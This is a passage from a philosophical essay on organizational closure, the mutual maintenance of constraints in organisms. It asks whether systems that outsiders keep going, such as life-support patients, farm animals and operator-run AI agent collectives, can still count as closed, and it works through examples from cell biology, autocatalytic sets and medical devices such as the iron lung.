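# Can a system that others keep going be organizationally closed? Life support, domestication and operator-run AI collectives

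## What closure is, and why artifacts are usually denied it

Organizational closure is a property of systems whose working parts maintain one another. Philosophers and theoretical biologists use the idea to explain how an organism lasts although its materials keep decaying, and how it differs from a machine. They usually treat organisms as closed and artifacts as not, because people build and repair artifacts. But some organisms also need others to keep them going, such as a hospital patient on a ventilator or a farm animal that depends on its farmer.

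The same question arises for AI collectives, groups of AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks) that share tasks, messages, files or memory. Each collective has an operator, the organization whose staff, software and machines run it. Deciding whether a collective is closed requires examining what its agents do for one another, unless dependence on an operator already rules closure out.

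### A cell and a watch

Bich (2024) points out in *Biological Organization* that the proteins in a living cell degrade spontaneously, that they lose their shape when temperature or acidity changes, and that the cell breaks down those it no longer needs. The cell survives because it keeps building replacements. Ribosomes, its protein-building machinery, assemble new enzymes. Enzymes drive the reactions that make materials for the ribosomes and the membrane, and the membrane holds the mixture together so that the reactions can continue. If any one of these fails, the others eventually fail too.

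A watch also has parts that work together. The spring turns the gears, and the escapement lets the spring unwind at a steady rate. But the parts do not make or repair each other. When a gear tooth wears down, a watchmaker cuts a new one.

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, distinguish processes from constraints. A process is a transformation, such as a chemical reaction or the flow of blood. A constraint shapes a process while staying unchanged on the time scale of that process. Blood vessels, for example, carry oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse, and the delivery leaves their layout unchanged. Over longer periods the body grows new vessels and the layout changes, so a vessel is a constraint only relative to a particular process and time scale.

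Constraints wear out too, and something has to repair or replace them. One constraint depends on another when the second shapes the process that produces or repairs the first. An enzyme depends on ribosomes and on messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene that ribosomes read, because both guide the building of the enzyme and are still there afterwards. Dependence can also run in only one direction. An inclined plane shapes the path of a ball rolling down it, but the rolling does nothing to maintain the plane. A set of constraints has closure when each member depends on another member and helps to maintain another member.

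### Open to matter, closed in organization

"Closed" describes a cell's constraints rather than its materials. The cell takes in food and gives off heat and waste, but the constraints that channel this flow of matter and energy maintain one another. Montévil and Mossio add that closure is not independence. A closed system always exists under conditions it did not make, and some of the constraints acting on it lie outside the loop.

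Full independence would be self-sufficiency, the ability to persist without outside maintenance. If outside maintenance means anything that helps a system persist but that the system does not produce or maintain, then sunlight and food count, and no organism is self-sufficient. Closure must therefore be weaker than self-sufficiency, since otherwise nothing would have it.

Closure also requires more than circularity. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes and seas, and the water returns to the clouds. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, deny that this cycle is closed. Each stage turns into the next, but the cycle does not produce the slope of the ground that directs the water. They grant that a river digs its own bed, but they argue that the water cycle would exist even if rivers did not erode their beds, whereas a cell that stopped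 making enzymes would soon cease to exist.

### From Kant to closure of constraints

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790), which describes organisms as "natural purposes", meaning that their parts produce and maintain each other and the whole. Kant had trouble fitting this into a science of purposeless laws. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, his modern successors try to solve this problem by keeping his commitment to both mechanism and purpose but reinterpreting purpose as something that living systems bring about causally.

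The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed organizational closure in 1967 and paired it with openness to matter and energy. Later writers kept the pairing, but it remained unclear which things in an organism form the closed loop. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen answered with a distinction from Aristotle. In a reaction that an enzyme speeds up, the starting chemicals are the material cause (they turn into the product) and the enzyme is the efficient cause (it makes the change happen and is not used up). For Rosen, an organism is a system that itself produces every efficient cause within it.

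Taken literally, that "every" would disqualify a person with an artificial heart valve. The later account, developed in Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's 2015 book on biological autonomy and in Mossio's papers with Maël Montévil and Leonardo Bich, replaces Rosen's efficient causes with constraints. Mossio and Bich require only that a system's activity maintain at least some of the constraints that make the activity possible. Bich's more recent work gives more weight to regulation, which means adjusting a system's processes in response to changes, as distinct from carrying them out.

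Other closure concepts have developed alongside this one. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) lists eight, from Ashby's closure to information (1952) to the closure of constraints, and criticizes the confusion of organizational closure with feedback loops and recursive algorithms. The confusion matters for AI collectives because they can easily contain both. A program that calls itself forms a loop, as do two agents that correct each other's drafts, but a loop can exist without any part of it keeping another part in existence.

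### The artifact argument

The usual case against artifacts fits into three lines:

1. A closed system maintains its own parts.
2. Others maintain the parts of an artifact.
3. So artifacts are not closed.

Some of the support for it concerns purpose. A knife's purpose comes from whoever designed it or uses it, and Mossio and Bich call this extrinsic purpose. An organism has intrinsic purpose, because its activity helps to secure the conditions of its own existence, and they identify its goal with those conditions. A thermostat keeps a room within a range that a user picked, while a body keeps its temperature within the range it needs to live. Mossio and Bich object to descriptions in terms of feedback because they fit both cases equally well.

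This is a real difference between a thermostat and a body, but showing that a system serves a user's purpose doesn't show that it has none of its own. A farmer keeps a cow for milk, and the cow's heart and lungs still maintain the cow.

Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology, made a related point about identity in a 1968 essay, writing that "to the artifact the identity is accorded". A clock counts as one thing because people with memories and traditions treat it as one. People cannot get their own identity this way, because each person would then need someone else to confer it, and so on without end. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde apply the argument to robots in *Defining Agency* (2009). They observe that people often call a robot an agent merely because its frame holds the pieces together and its performance looks useful to a designer. Jonas's argument establishes that treating something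 as a unit does not make it one in the sense that matters here. It does not rule out that something people treat as a unit is also one on its own account, as a cow with a numbered ear tag is.

The third consideration is durability. Montévil and Mossio remark in a footnote, as an intuition, that the components of a computer do not disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart, whereas the parts of an organism exist only as long as the organism does. Biologists of this school use the term "precariousness" to mean that the parts decay unless the system's own activity keeps renewing them. Mossio and Bich repeat the remark but warn that it is not enough, since the stages of the water cycle also depend on one another. The speed of decay can't be what separates organisms from computers, because bone is durable too, and a skeleton long outlasts its owner. But a living body maintains its bones,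 while computer parts slowly wear out and nothing in an ordinary computer rebuilds them.

These are decent reasons for denying closure to a knife, a watch or a desktop computer, but oddly, none of them relies on premise 2. The watch lacks closure because its gears do nothing to maintain each other, and it would still lack closure if there were no watchmakers. People repair watches because watches can't do it themselves, so the need for outside repair is a result of the lack of closure.

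The argument therefore has a gap. If premise 1 means that a closed system maintains all its parts without help, it is false on the account it is meant to express. In *Closure, causal*, Mossio (2013) says that the processes of a closed system "collectively contribute" to the conditions under which the whole can exist, which allows for other contributors. If premise 1 means only that some of the system's parts maintain one another, premise 2 does not contradict it, because others may help to maintain a system that also maintains itself. To reach the conclusion, premise 2 would have to say that *only* others maintain the parts of an artifact. That is true of watches, but we learn it by looking inside the watch, not from the label "artifact".

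The fact that artifacts are manufactured may not be a reason to deny them closure. Bich contrasts organisms with artifacts "produced from without", but Mossio and Bich also say that closure involves a system maintaining itself, not generating itself. If so, an artifact's origin does not determine whether its parts maintain one another now.

### Patients and domesticated organisms

The gap matters in practice because many real cases fall into it. A surgeon who stitches an artery repairs one of the patient's parts, just as a watchmaker repairs parts of a watch. A ventilator moves air that the patient's own muscles would normally move. A farmer may feed and shelter a cow and choose its mate. If we replace "artifact" with "patient" or "cow", the two premises imply that the patient and the cow are not closed.

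Barandiaran and colleagues come close to this challenge while discussing something else. They describe a kitten warmed by its mother and a patient treated by a doctor. In both cases, they say, somebody else drives the interaction, but it serves a need set by the organism's own organization. They still class the kitten as an individual that produces and repairs itself. In a footnote they add that a self-defined identity depends on a "web of necessary relations" to develop and survive. They take all of this as obvious and don't argue for it, so it is evidence of what people in the field find natural to say, not proof that a system can stay closed when it depends on outside help.

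A defender of the artifact argument might say that the patient is not closed, but would then have to say the same of newborns, which is hard to accept. A better reply is that outside help takes several forms, and that closure may tolerate some but not others. Outsiders may supply food, do the work of an organ, take over regulation or reproduction, or make and repair parts. This reply does not save the argument as stated, because premise 2 does not distinguish between these forms, but it does mean that each must be examined separately. The answer may well differ between a patient who has lost the use of the lungs and one whose whole body has lost its central regulation.

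### Two conclusions to keep apart

The challenge supports only the modest claim that outside maintenance does not by itself exclude closure. It does not follow that AI collectives are closed, which would need a separate argument. Conservators maintain the paintings in a museum, for example, and if the artifact argument fails, we still have no reason to think the paintings are closed.

To support the stronger claim, someone would have to name constraints within a collective and show which other member maintains each one, leaving out everything the operator supplies. Mossio and Bich would expect the search to fail. They call closure beyond biology highly unlikely, know of no clear example among non-living chemical networks, and suspect that any real one would be complex enough to sit "at the edge" of biology. Their reasons concern chemistry, and it is not obvious how far they apply to software.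 Those reasons still justify low initial odds for the stronger claim, but they have no bearing on the modest one.

### Why closure matters for agency

The dispute bears on which systems can act, as well as on how to sort organisms from machines, because Barandiaran and colleagues connect closure to agency. On their account, an agent must define its own individuality, be an active source of its interactions with its environment, and regulate those interactions by its own norms. The second and third conditions presuppose the first, because there must be a system before it can act or have norms.

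If an operator lists forty agents on a screen and calls them a team, the team has accorded identity, the same kind a clock has. To meet the individuality condition, the agents would need to form a network in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation. This condition is close to closure but looser, because Barandiaran and colleagues define it over processes, while Montévil and Mossio define closure over constraints. It is also wider in scope, since Barandiaran and colleagues allow the processes to be patterns of brain activity or social habits as well as chemical reactions, and they say that agency need not be confined to living things.

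An AI collective that passed this test would be closed, but to be an agent it would also have to direct its own interactions with its surroundings, and do so by norms that arise from its own organization rather than from its operator's instructions. The kitten fails the first requirement because, although being warmed serves its needs, its mother does the warming. Parkinson's disease shows why the second is needed. A person with the disease is an individual and the source of the tremor, but the tremor is not an action, because no norm of the person's governs it.

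## How a closed system can depend on things it does not make

Whether a system can receive outside help and still be closed depends on details that an informal definition leaves out, such as which kinds of dependence count and what happens to a set when it loses a member. Montévil and Mossio supply most of these details, and their definitions allow a closed system to depend on much that it does not make.

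### The definitions in full

A constraint shapes a process and stays unchanged at that process's time scale. Formally, the outcome must differ from what it would be without the constraint, and only the constraint's features that make this difference must be the same afterwards. An enzyme therefore qualifies even though it binds to another molecule while it works, because it then releases the molecule and returns to its original state.

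Montévil and Mossio count the heart as a constraint, although it gives energy to the blood and so seems to lose something of its own. They argue that the energy comes from chemicals stored in the heart's muscle cells, and that this fuel belongs to the process. The constraint is the heart's "architecture", which includes its shape, its contracting fibres and the tissue that conducts the beat, and which is much the same after a beat as before. Someone who supplies the fuel has therefore not taken over any of the heart's work.

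A constraint C1 depends on a constraint C2 only if C2 shapes a process that produces features C1 needs to do its own work. One process feeding the next is not enough. Suppose one enzyme in a test tube turns a sugar into an intermediate, and another turns the intermediate into alcohol. The second reaction uses the product of the first, but neither enzyme helps to build the other, so neither depends on the other as a constraint.

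C1 depends directly on C2 when C2 acts on the last step that gives C1 some feature it needs. In cells like ours, for example, other proteins help an enzyme fold into the right shape after the ribosome has assembled it. The enzyme depends directly on these helpers for its shape, and only indirectly on messenger RNA, which acts earlier. But messenger RNA also affects how many copies of the enzyme the cell makes, and that dependence is direct.

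With these pieces in place, a set of constraints has overall closure if each member meets two requirements:

1. It depends directly on at least one other member.
2. At least one other member depends on it, whether directly or indirectly.

The organs of two strangers on opposite sides of the world, taken as one set, satisfy this definition, since each organ has the links it needs inside its own body. Strict closure excludes such cases by also requiring that the set cannot be split into two closed sets. The organs of a single animal are the standard example of strict closure. Montévil and Mossio also describe a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. The members need one another, but many steps separate the hunt from the upkeep of anyone's body, so the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect and the group has only overall closure. Montévil and Mossio use "closure" without qualification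 to mean strict closure.

The requirement of direct dependence is the least well supported part of the definition. Montévil and Mossio think that something as complex as an organism could not exist unless each of its constraints were closely controlled by other constraints, but they admit that their paper gives no theoretical justification for this. Without the requirement, many more systems would count as closed, perhaps including the band of hunters and cooks.

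### A supporter outside the loop

To illustrate the definition, Montévil and Mossio draw a network of five constraints. C2, C3 and C4 each depend on another constraint and help to maintain another, so they form the closed set. C1 is outside the set because it depends on one of the others but maintains none of them. C5 is also outside, because it helps to maintain the set but nothing in the set maintains it.

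If C5 disappeared, some member of the loop would lose a feature it needs, and the damage could spread until nothing of the loop was left. C2, C3 and C4 still count as closed in the diagram, because the definition requires each member to have the right links to other members but does not forbid further links to outsiders. Montévil and Mossio have things like C5 in mind when they write that closure is not independence.

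Closure also takes time to observe. Nerves act in a fraction of a second, while the upkeep of bone takes a substantial part of an animal's life, and a description of the network has to cover both. An hour's observation of a body would miss most of the links. Showing that a system lacks closure takes long observation too, because a part that nothing seems to maintain today may be repaired next month.

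### A chemical network in a rock pore

Bich (2019) gives a concrete chemical example in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, where he asks how closure could have existed before there were complete cells. He imagines a small network of catalysts, molecules that speed up reactions without being used up. One catalyst controls the reaction that makes a second, and the second controls either the reaction that makes the first or a step leading to it. This network already has a basic form of closure.

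But the network cannot make a membrane. In open water its molecules would drift apart and stop meeting often enough to react. If the network sits in a tiny pore in a rock, the walls keep the molecules close enough to go on reacting. The pore shapes the reactions but they do not change it, so it is a constraint rather than food. The network needs the pore but had no part in forming it.

Bich concludes that the pore is not part of the closed system, but that the network is still closed. He writes that closure determines "a subset of its own conditions of existence, not all of them". He thinks people who see a problem here confuse closure with self-sufficiency. The constraints that belong to a closed system are the ones it maintains, but the system is self-sufficient only if those constraints are enough to keep it going.

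The network is hypothetical, as Bich says, so it can test the definition of closure but is not evidence that closed chemistry ever existed in rocks. Under that definition, the network counts as closed even though it needs the pore, which is a sensible result. Anyone who denies that it is closed because it needs the pore would have to explain why a fish is different, since a fish needs the lake bed to hold its water.

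The pore example leaves out an important case, in which an outsider takes over work that a member of the network used to do. The network never had a membrane, so the pore does not replace any member's work. When an outsider does replace a member's work, the network loses something, and this can change whether the network is closed.

### Three constraints and a device

Suppose three constraints form a closed ring in which A depends directly on B, B on C, and C on A. Then B fails, and a device that people elsewhere build and repair takes over its work. A now depends on the device and C still depends on A, but nothing depends on C any more, because B was the only thing C helped to maintain.

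To find out whether anything is still closed, we set the device aside, which means we leave it running but don't count it as a member of the set or its support as support from a member. A then has nothing in the set to depend on, so it drops out. C has lost its only support and drops out too. No closed subset remains, even though A and C may go on working for years.

If A had instead always depended directly on both B and C, then after the same failure and replacement, A would depend on the device and C, and C would depend on A. A and C would still maintain each other, so they would form a closed subset that excludes the device.

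| | Ring only | Ring with an extra link |
|---|---|---|
| A depends on | B | B and C |
| B depends on | C | C |
| C depends on | A | A |
| After the device replaces B, A depends on | the device | the device and C |
| Closed subset that remains | none | A and C |

The device is the same and does the same job in both columns, but replacing a part with it destroys closure only in the left column. Whether closure survives the replacement therefore depends on the links that remain.

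Setting the device aside is different from switching it off. If someone switches it off, A loses what the device gave it and decays, and C decays soon after, in both networks. This shows that neither network is self-sufficient, but it doesn't show which of them is closed.

A still depends on C after the replacement, even if A would decay without the device, because C still helps to produce some feature that A needs. Dependence does not require that one constraint be enough to maintain another. The heart, for example, cannot maintain the lungs alone.

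A simplified piece of cell biology fits the second network. A is the enzyme that copies genes into messenger RNA, B is the helper proteins that fold new proteins, and C is the messenger RNA. The enzyme makes the messenger RNA, the messenger RNA affects the number of both helpers and enzyme copies, and the helpers give the enzyme its shape. If an experimenter folded the enzyme from outside, the enzyme and the messenger RNA would still depend on each other. The extra link, from C to A, exists because the enzyme's shape and its number of copies come from different sources. If C influenced A only through an earlier stage of a process that B finished, A would depend on C only indirectly, and A and C would no longer form a closed subset.

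Montévil and Mossio note in a footnote that a system in which each constraint depends on only one other is a single closed chain and contains no smaller closed set. Organisms are built differently, since many of their constraints depend on the cell membrane, ribosomes or blood vessels. This gives some reason to expect that a body stays closed when an outsider takes over one of its functions, but it doesn't guarantee it, because extra links help only when they bypass the lost part. If twenty constraints each depended on B alone, and B depended on all twenty, the network would have forty links but no closed subset once a device replaced B.

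### What the food set allows

Origin-of-life researchers have studied a related problem mathematically. The biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that sets of molecules might catalyse one another's formation, and Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel developed the idea into a theory of "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated" sets, or RAFs. *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm* (Hordijk, 2023) describes a chemical system by four lists: the types of molecule, the reactions, which molecules catalyse which reactions, and a food set F of molecules that the environment provides.

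For any group of reactions, write cl(F) for everything they can build from the food, including the food itself. (Hordijk calls this the "closure" of the food set, which is a different use of the word.) The group is a RAF if every reaction r in it meets two conditions:

1. At least one catalyst of r is in cl(F).
2. All the ingredients of r are in cl(F).

Because cl(F) contains the food, a catalyst can itself be food. *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture* (2017) says more plainly that each reaction needs a catalyst that is either a product of the set or present in the food set. "Food" therefore includes both materials that reactions use up and constraints that shape the reactions, which are distinct in organizational closure.

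In *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis* by Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026), even a single reaction qualifies as a RAF if all its ingredients and its catalyst are food. Nothing in that reaction maintains anything else. If we set the outside catalyst aside, no closed subset remains, as in the ring that lost B. A RAF is self-sustaining in that it can continue as long as food is supplied, which may be true of a system with no closure at all.

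Hordijk gives a procedure for finding RAFs that closely resembles the test used above. It starts with all the reactions, works out what they can build from the food, and deletes every reaction that lacks a catalyst or an ingredient. It then repeats this with the remaining reactions until there is nothing more to delete. In his example of six reactions, one has no catalyst and is deleted first. It was the only source of another reaction's catalyst, so that reaction is deleted next, and the remaining four form a RAF. Two of these four form a smaller RAF, in which their products catalyse each other's formation. A search for closure instead deletes any constraint that no remaining member directly supports, or that no remaining member depends on, and repeats. Support from outside is enough to prevent deletion in Hordijk's procedure but not in this one.

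In some RAFs, called "constructively autocatalytic" sets or CAFs, the reactions can occur in an order such that every catalyst is ready when a reaction needs it. Other RAFs cannot start this way. For example, if two catalysts make each other and neither is food, one of the reactions must first happen slowly without its catalyst. Golnik and colleagues also prove that every RAF that is not a CAF contains a loop that does not run through the food. Each reaction in this loop uses a non-food molecule produced by another reaction in the loop or, in the smallest case, by the reaction itself.

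Such a loop may run through ingredients, which are not constraints. But if every reaction in the RAF has at least one catalyst from outside the food set, a further theorem guarantees a loop that runs through catalysts alone. Each catalyst in this loop speeds up a reaction that produces the next. If the loop has two or more members, it meets Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure. A single molecule that catalyses its own formation also satisfies the theorem, but not their definition, which requires each constraint to depend on another constraint.

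The converse of the theorem is false, because a CAF can contain such a loop. Suppose that two catalysts make each other, and that the environment supplies a third catalyst that can produce one of the pair. The outside catalyst gets the system started, so the system is a CAF, and the pair still maintain each other afterwards.

All of this depends on an accurate record of what catalyses each reaction. *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* (2026) includes a lemma showing that, for any group of reactions that can build its ingredients from the food, there are infinitely many ways to assign catalysts that make the group a RAF. Mathematics can find the loops in a network, but experiments are needed to establish that the links are real. The same is true of the links in any claim about closure.

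### The forms of outside maintenance

The cases so far differ in what the outsider contributes. The list below groups them by how that contribution affects the links between constraints.

| Form | What outsiders do | Example | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Deliver matter or energy that the system uses up | Bacteria living inside a host trade amino acids with it | All links remain |
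| Standing conditions | Provide a constraint that the system uses but never maintained | The rock pore | All links remain, and one arrives from outside |
| Replacement of a function | Do the work of a constraint that the system used to maintain | A parasite takes the place of a fish's tongue | A member drops out with its links |
| Regulation | Adjust processes in response to changes | A keeper turns up the heat when chicks get cold | Regulating constraints may drop out while those that carry out the processes remain |
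| Reproduction | Bring about the next generation | A breeder chooses a cow's mate | The living animal's own links remain |
| Manufacture and repair | Build parts or restore worn ones | A surgeon stitches an artery | The part remains a member if the system also helps to maintain it |

Bich uses the real case of a fish's tongue to show how far outside replacement can go. The crustacean *Cymothoa exigua* enters a fish and cuts the blood vessels of its tongue until the tongue falls off. It then attaches itself to the stump and serves as a new tongue. In Bich's view the fish is still closed, because a closed system can extend its network to other organisms without losing its closure. The worked example suggests a small correction, which is that we need to check each time whether the system is still closed. It is easy to believe that the fish is, because its heart, gills and liver do a great deal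 for one another that does not depend on the tongue.

Supply is the most harmless form of dependence, but what is supplied matters more than the fact that it is supplied. Bacteria in a biofilm, a layer of cells growing together on a surface, can respond to a nutrient shortage by passing one another nutrients, enzymes, or DNA that codes for the enzymes. A nutrient is material for a process, but an enzyme is a constraint on the process, so a bacterium that supplies an enzyme to a neighbour helps control the neighbour's chemistry. This can amount to replacement if the neighbour no longer makes that enzyme itself.

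Standing conditions and replacement can also be hard to tell apart after the fact. A device that took over from B last year may leave the system with exactly the same links as one that had always been there. Knowing the device's history helps us see where to look for missing links, but whether the system is closed now depends on the links it has now.

Whether an outsider repairs a system or replaces part of it also depends on how large a unit we describe. Montévil and Mossio point out, for example, that a body repairs its tissues and its population of enzymes by replacing individual cells and enzymes. The test gives more stable answers if we first say which constraint we mean and then ask what else maintains it.

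Most real maintainers provide several forms of support at once. A mother cat feeds her kittens milk, warms them and moves them when the nest gets wet. Averaging these into a single amount of dependence would be a mistake, because the kittens might depend on her completely for food and lose no internal links, while a much smaller intervention elsewhere could remove the one constraint that held a network together.

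### Is closure too easy to have?

If closure determines only some of a system's conditions of existence, how few can it determine? The definitions require only two constraints that maintain each other. An objection in *Against Organizational Functions* (Garson 2017) is therefore relevant, although it targets a theory of biological function rather than closure itself.

According to that theory, a part has a function because what it does helps maintain an organized system and thereby the part itself. For example, the heart pumps blood, which nourishes the heart's own cells. Garson revives a counterexample that Christopher Boorse published in 1976. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak and gives off a noxious gas that knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because of what it does, but nobody would say that its function is to knock out scientists.

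Supporters of the theory added the condition that different parts of the system must contribute to its upkeep in different ways, which excludes simple self-maintaining things such as candle flames. Garson offers panic disorder as a counterexample. People who have had a panic attack may become watchful for unusual sensations in their bodies and mistake a harmless one for a heart attack, which brings on another attack. They may also come to believe that some situation is dangerous and avoid it, so they never learn otherwise. The attacks in turn strengthen both the watchfulness and the belief. These components do different things and keep one another going, but it would be odd to say that panic attacks have the function of making people watchful.

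The hose poses little problem for closure as defined above. The only plausible constraint is the hole, which shapes the flow of gas and stops people from mending the hose. But the hole doesn't depend on another constraint that it also helps to maintain. Panic disorder is a harder case. A lasting belief and a habit of watchfulness can each shape many episodes without changing during any one of them. If each helps to bring about the episodes that renew the other, they look a lot like two constraints that maintain each other.

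Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, discusses several replies, one of which distinguishes closure from a mere cycle. Balls on a frictionless billiard table could bounce off one another forever, but the bouncing would not make or maintain the balls. Rider reports that panic disorder would count as a mere cycle by this standard. That seems too quick, because the disorder does appear to renew its own components, which are beliefs and habits. Settling the matter would require checking whether the dependences are direct and whether anything else in the person would sustain the beliefs and habits anyway.

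Another reply is that panic disorder belongs to a larger closed system, the person. Montévil and Mossio do not ascribe closure to a part of a larger closed system. This rule also affects where to draw the boundary around a system and its maintainers. The theory can then treat the disorder as a fault in regulation, since the nervous system responds as if there were danger when there is none. Garson anticipates a version of this reply and objects that restricting the theory to what helps whole organisms would mean giving up the aim of covering ecosystems and other organized systems. The objection is fair against a rule about organisms, but weaker against Montévil and Mossio's rule, which applies to larger closed systems of any kind.

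Rider's own defence is more radical. He treats closure as a general model that researchers adapt to particular cases, rather than a definition that a counterexample can refute. He borrows the biologist Richard Levins's idea that a model must trade off generality, realism and precision. On this view, a model general enough to fit every living thing will also fit some things that are not alive, and we should judge it by whether it helps with research. He cites work by Montévil, the cancer researcher Ana Soto and others on how breast tissue takes shape. Their model treats cells, nutrients and mechanical forces as layers of constraint, so experimenters can add or remove constraints to see what each contributes.

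This is a reasonable defence of closure as a research tool, but it creates a problem when the question is whether a particular system is closed. If we may stretch the model wherever it proves useful, then "this system is closed" comes close to meaning "it helps to describe this system as closed", and two researchers with different purposes could give different answers and both be right. Under Montévil and Mossio's stricter definitions, we must name the constraints and show that each depends on another. Garson's examples are a good reason to insist on this, and also to be careful about what we infer from the result. Two bad habits that keep each other going may well pass the test, but nobody would credit them with interests or agency for that reason. Garson allows that the theory might succeed as an account of autonomy or individuality, though he thinks it fails as an account of function.

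## Life support: replacing a bodily function from outside

Life support is a real example of the device that took over from B. When an organ fails, doctors connect the patient to a machine that does some of the organ's work, and other people build and repair the machine. Whether the patient is still organizationally closed depends on which of the body's constraints the machine replaces and how the remaining ones depend on each other.

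### What each device takes over

Breathing involves several processes. Muscles move air in and out of the lungs. Oxygen crosses the thin walls of the lungs' air sacs into the blood, and carbon dioxide crosses the other way. Red blood cells, pumped by the heart, carry the oxygen to the tissues, where enzymes use it to release energy from food. A mechanical ventilator takes over only the movement of air. It does the work of the diaphragm and the other breathing muscles, and if it also sets the rhythm, it replaces some of the brain's regulation of them. Most modern ventilators push air in through a tube or mask, up to a pressure or volume limit, according to lecture slides from Masaryk University. The patient's body still carries out the other processes, while hospital technicians or a supplier maintain the machine.

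Dialysis replaces the kidneys' filters. A machine passes the patient's blood along one side of a thin membrane and a salt solution along the other, so that wastes diffuse into the solution. Lower pressure on the solution's side draws out excess water. *Saving Lives with Living Machines* (MIT Technology Review, 2003) calls clearing wastes the kidney's "most basic function", but kidneys also release a hormone that prompts the bone marrow to make red blood cells. The machine does not make this hormone, so doctors often give it as a drug. Clinic staff usually run and service the machine. In peritoneal dialysis, which patients can do at home, fluid runs through a catheter into the abdomen, and the abdomen's own lining serves as the membrane. Outsiders provide the fluid and catheter, but the patient's body maintains the lining.

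Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes over more of the breathing sequence than a ventilator does. Blood leaves the body through one catheter, a machine adds oxygen, and the blood returns through another, according to the health information site GoodRx. The machine's membrane replaces the walls of the air sacs, and in some arrangements its pump also does most of the heart's work. The patient's red cells still carry the oxygen, and the tissues still use it. Specialist staff watch the circuit and change worn parts. In the heart-lung machines used during surgery, the membranes damage blood cells and proteins, which limits the machines' use to several hours, according to Masaryk University. ECMO circuits run for much longer, but the patient's marrow still has to replace blood cells as they wear out.

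A ventricular assist device is a pump that surgeons usually attach to the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. It draws blood from the ventricle and pushes it into the aorta. The right side of the heart normally still pumps blood through the lungs. The patient charges the batteries and cleans the skin where the power cable comes out, a hospital team adjusts the pump, and the manufacturer supplies parts. Long-term artificial organs need servicing, which is the subject of *What pacemakers can teach us about the ethics of maintaining artificial organs*. The companies that own the patents and software may also influence this servicing. *Intellectual property rights over ‘integrated’ medical devices* (2025) argues that such rights can affect how patients obtain, use and modify their devices.

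Intravenous feeding supplies sugar, amino acids, fats and vitamins that the body uses up, but it also bypasses the gut, whose enzymes and lining would normally break food down and let it into the blood. *Ecosystem health and malfunctions* illustrates closure with the heart and the stomach. The stomach needs the blood that the heart pumps, and the heart needs the food that the stomach digests. In someone fed entirely through a vein, the heart no longer needs the stomach, although the stomach still needs the heart. The liver still processes the nutrients, and every cell still builds its own proteins from them. A pharmacist mixes the bags, and a nurse or the patient connects them.

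| Device | Roughly how much of the normal function it supplies | How long people live with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | Up to all the movement of air, but no gas exchange | Decades in some cases |
| Dialysis machine | About 10 to 15 per cent of the small waste molecules that healthy kidneys would remove | Often years, sometimes decades |
| ECMO | Up to all the gas exchange, and in some arrangements most of the pumping | Usually days or weeks, and about half of adults survive to leave hospital |
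| Ventricular assist device | Up to the left ventricle's full output at rest | More than half of people with current pumps live at least five years |
| Intravenous feeding | Up to all the nutrients | Years, and decades for some |

These figures are approximate, and survival depends at least as much on the illness as on the device. They are also a poor guide to closure, because the share of a function supplied from outside doesn't measure how many of the body's constraints still maintain one another. A ventilator can move all the air a patient breathes and leave nearly every other link in the body as it was.

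### Seventy-three years with an iron lung

Martha Lillard of Shawnee, Oklahoma, caught polio in 1953, just after her fifth birthday, and depended on iron lungs until she died on 26 June 2026, aged 78. An iron lung is an early kind of ventilator. The patient lies in a metal chamber with only the head outside, and changes in the air pressure inside move air in and out of the lungs.

Martha Lillard spent nearly all her time in an iron lung as a child but later needed it only at night, according to KGOU's *Martha Lillard, last American using iron lung, dies in Shawnee* (2026). She lived alone for many years, cooked for herself and for a time drove a car. WTOP News' *Martha Lillard, last US polio patient using iron lung, dies at 78* (2026) reports that she had less than a quarter of normal lung capacity even before she caught COVID-19, and that she spent almost 24 hours a day in the machine for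 her last two years.

One of her machines began to break down in the 1990s, and the hospitals and museums she approached had either thrown theirs away or wouldn't part with them. She bought a replacement from a man in Utah, as UOL's *'Salvou a minha vida'* (2024) recounts, but nobody made the seal that fitted around her neck any more. Once, when an ice storm cut off the electricity, her emergency generator didn't work either, and she had to call 911. In her last years she and her sister searched desperately for someone to repair the machine.

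Meanwhile her body kept rebuilding itself. Red blood cells last about four months, so her marrow must have replaced them roughly two hundred times over those 73 years. The iron lung made none of these cells, though it moved the air her body needed to make them.

According to The Boston Globe's *Paul Alexander, who spent seven decades using iron lung, dies at 78* (2024), Paul Alexander, a Texan with a similar history, caught polio in 1952 at age six, needed an iron lung for more than 70 years and died on 11 March 2024 at 78. He painted, wrote a book and, according to MPR News' *Paul Alexander, forced into an iron lung by polio in 1952, dies* (2024), worked for years as an attorney. Guinness World Records recognized him as the person who lived longest in an iron lung. Lillard's dates span a slightly longer period, but for much of it she used the machine only while she slept.

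Alexander taught himself to breathe without the machine for minutes and eventually for hours, but he had to go back to it every day (Deseret News, 2024). Barandiaran, in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, says a system is in a "precarious region" when it is still alive but will inevitably die unless something changes. Alexander entered such a region whenever he left the iron lung, and the change he needed was to get back in. His heart, liver and marrow kept maintaining one another both in and out of the iron lung, which is a reason to treat closure as a separate question from how long someone can last.

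### Setting the ventilator aside

Suppose a patient is alert, but her breathing muscles are completely paralysed and a ventilator moves all her air. If we leave the ventilator out of the analysis, her diaphragm is no longer part of the organizationally closed system, because nothing depends on its work, even though it still receives blood from the rest of her body.

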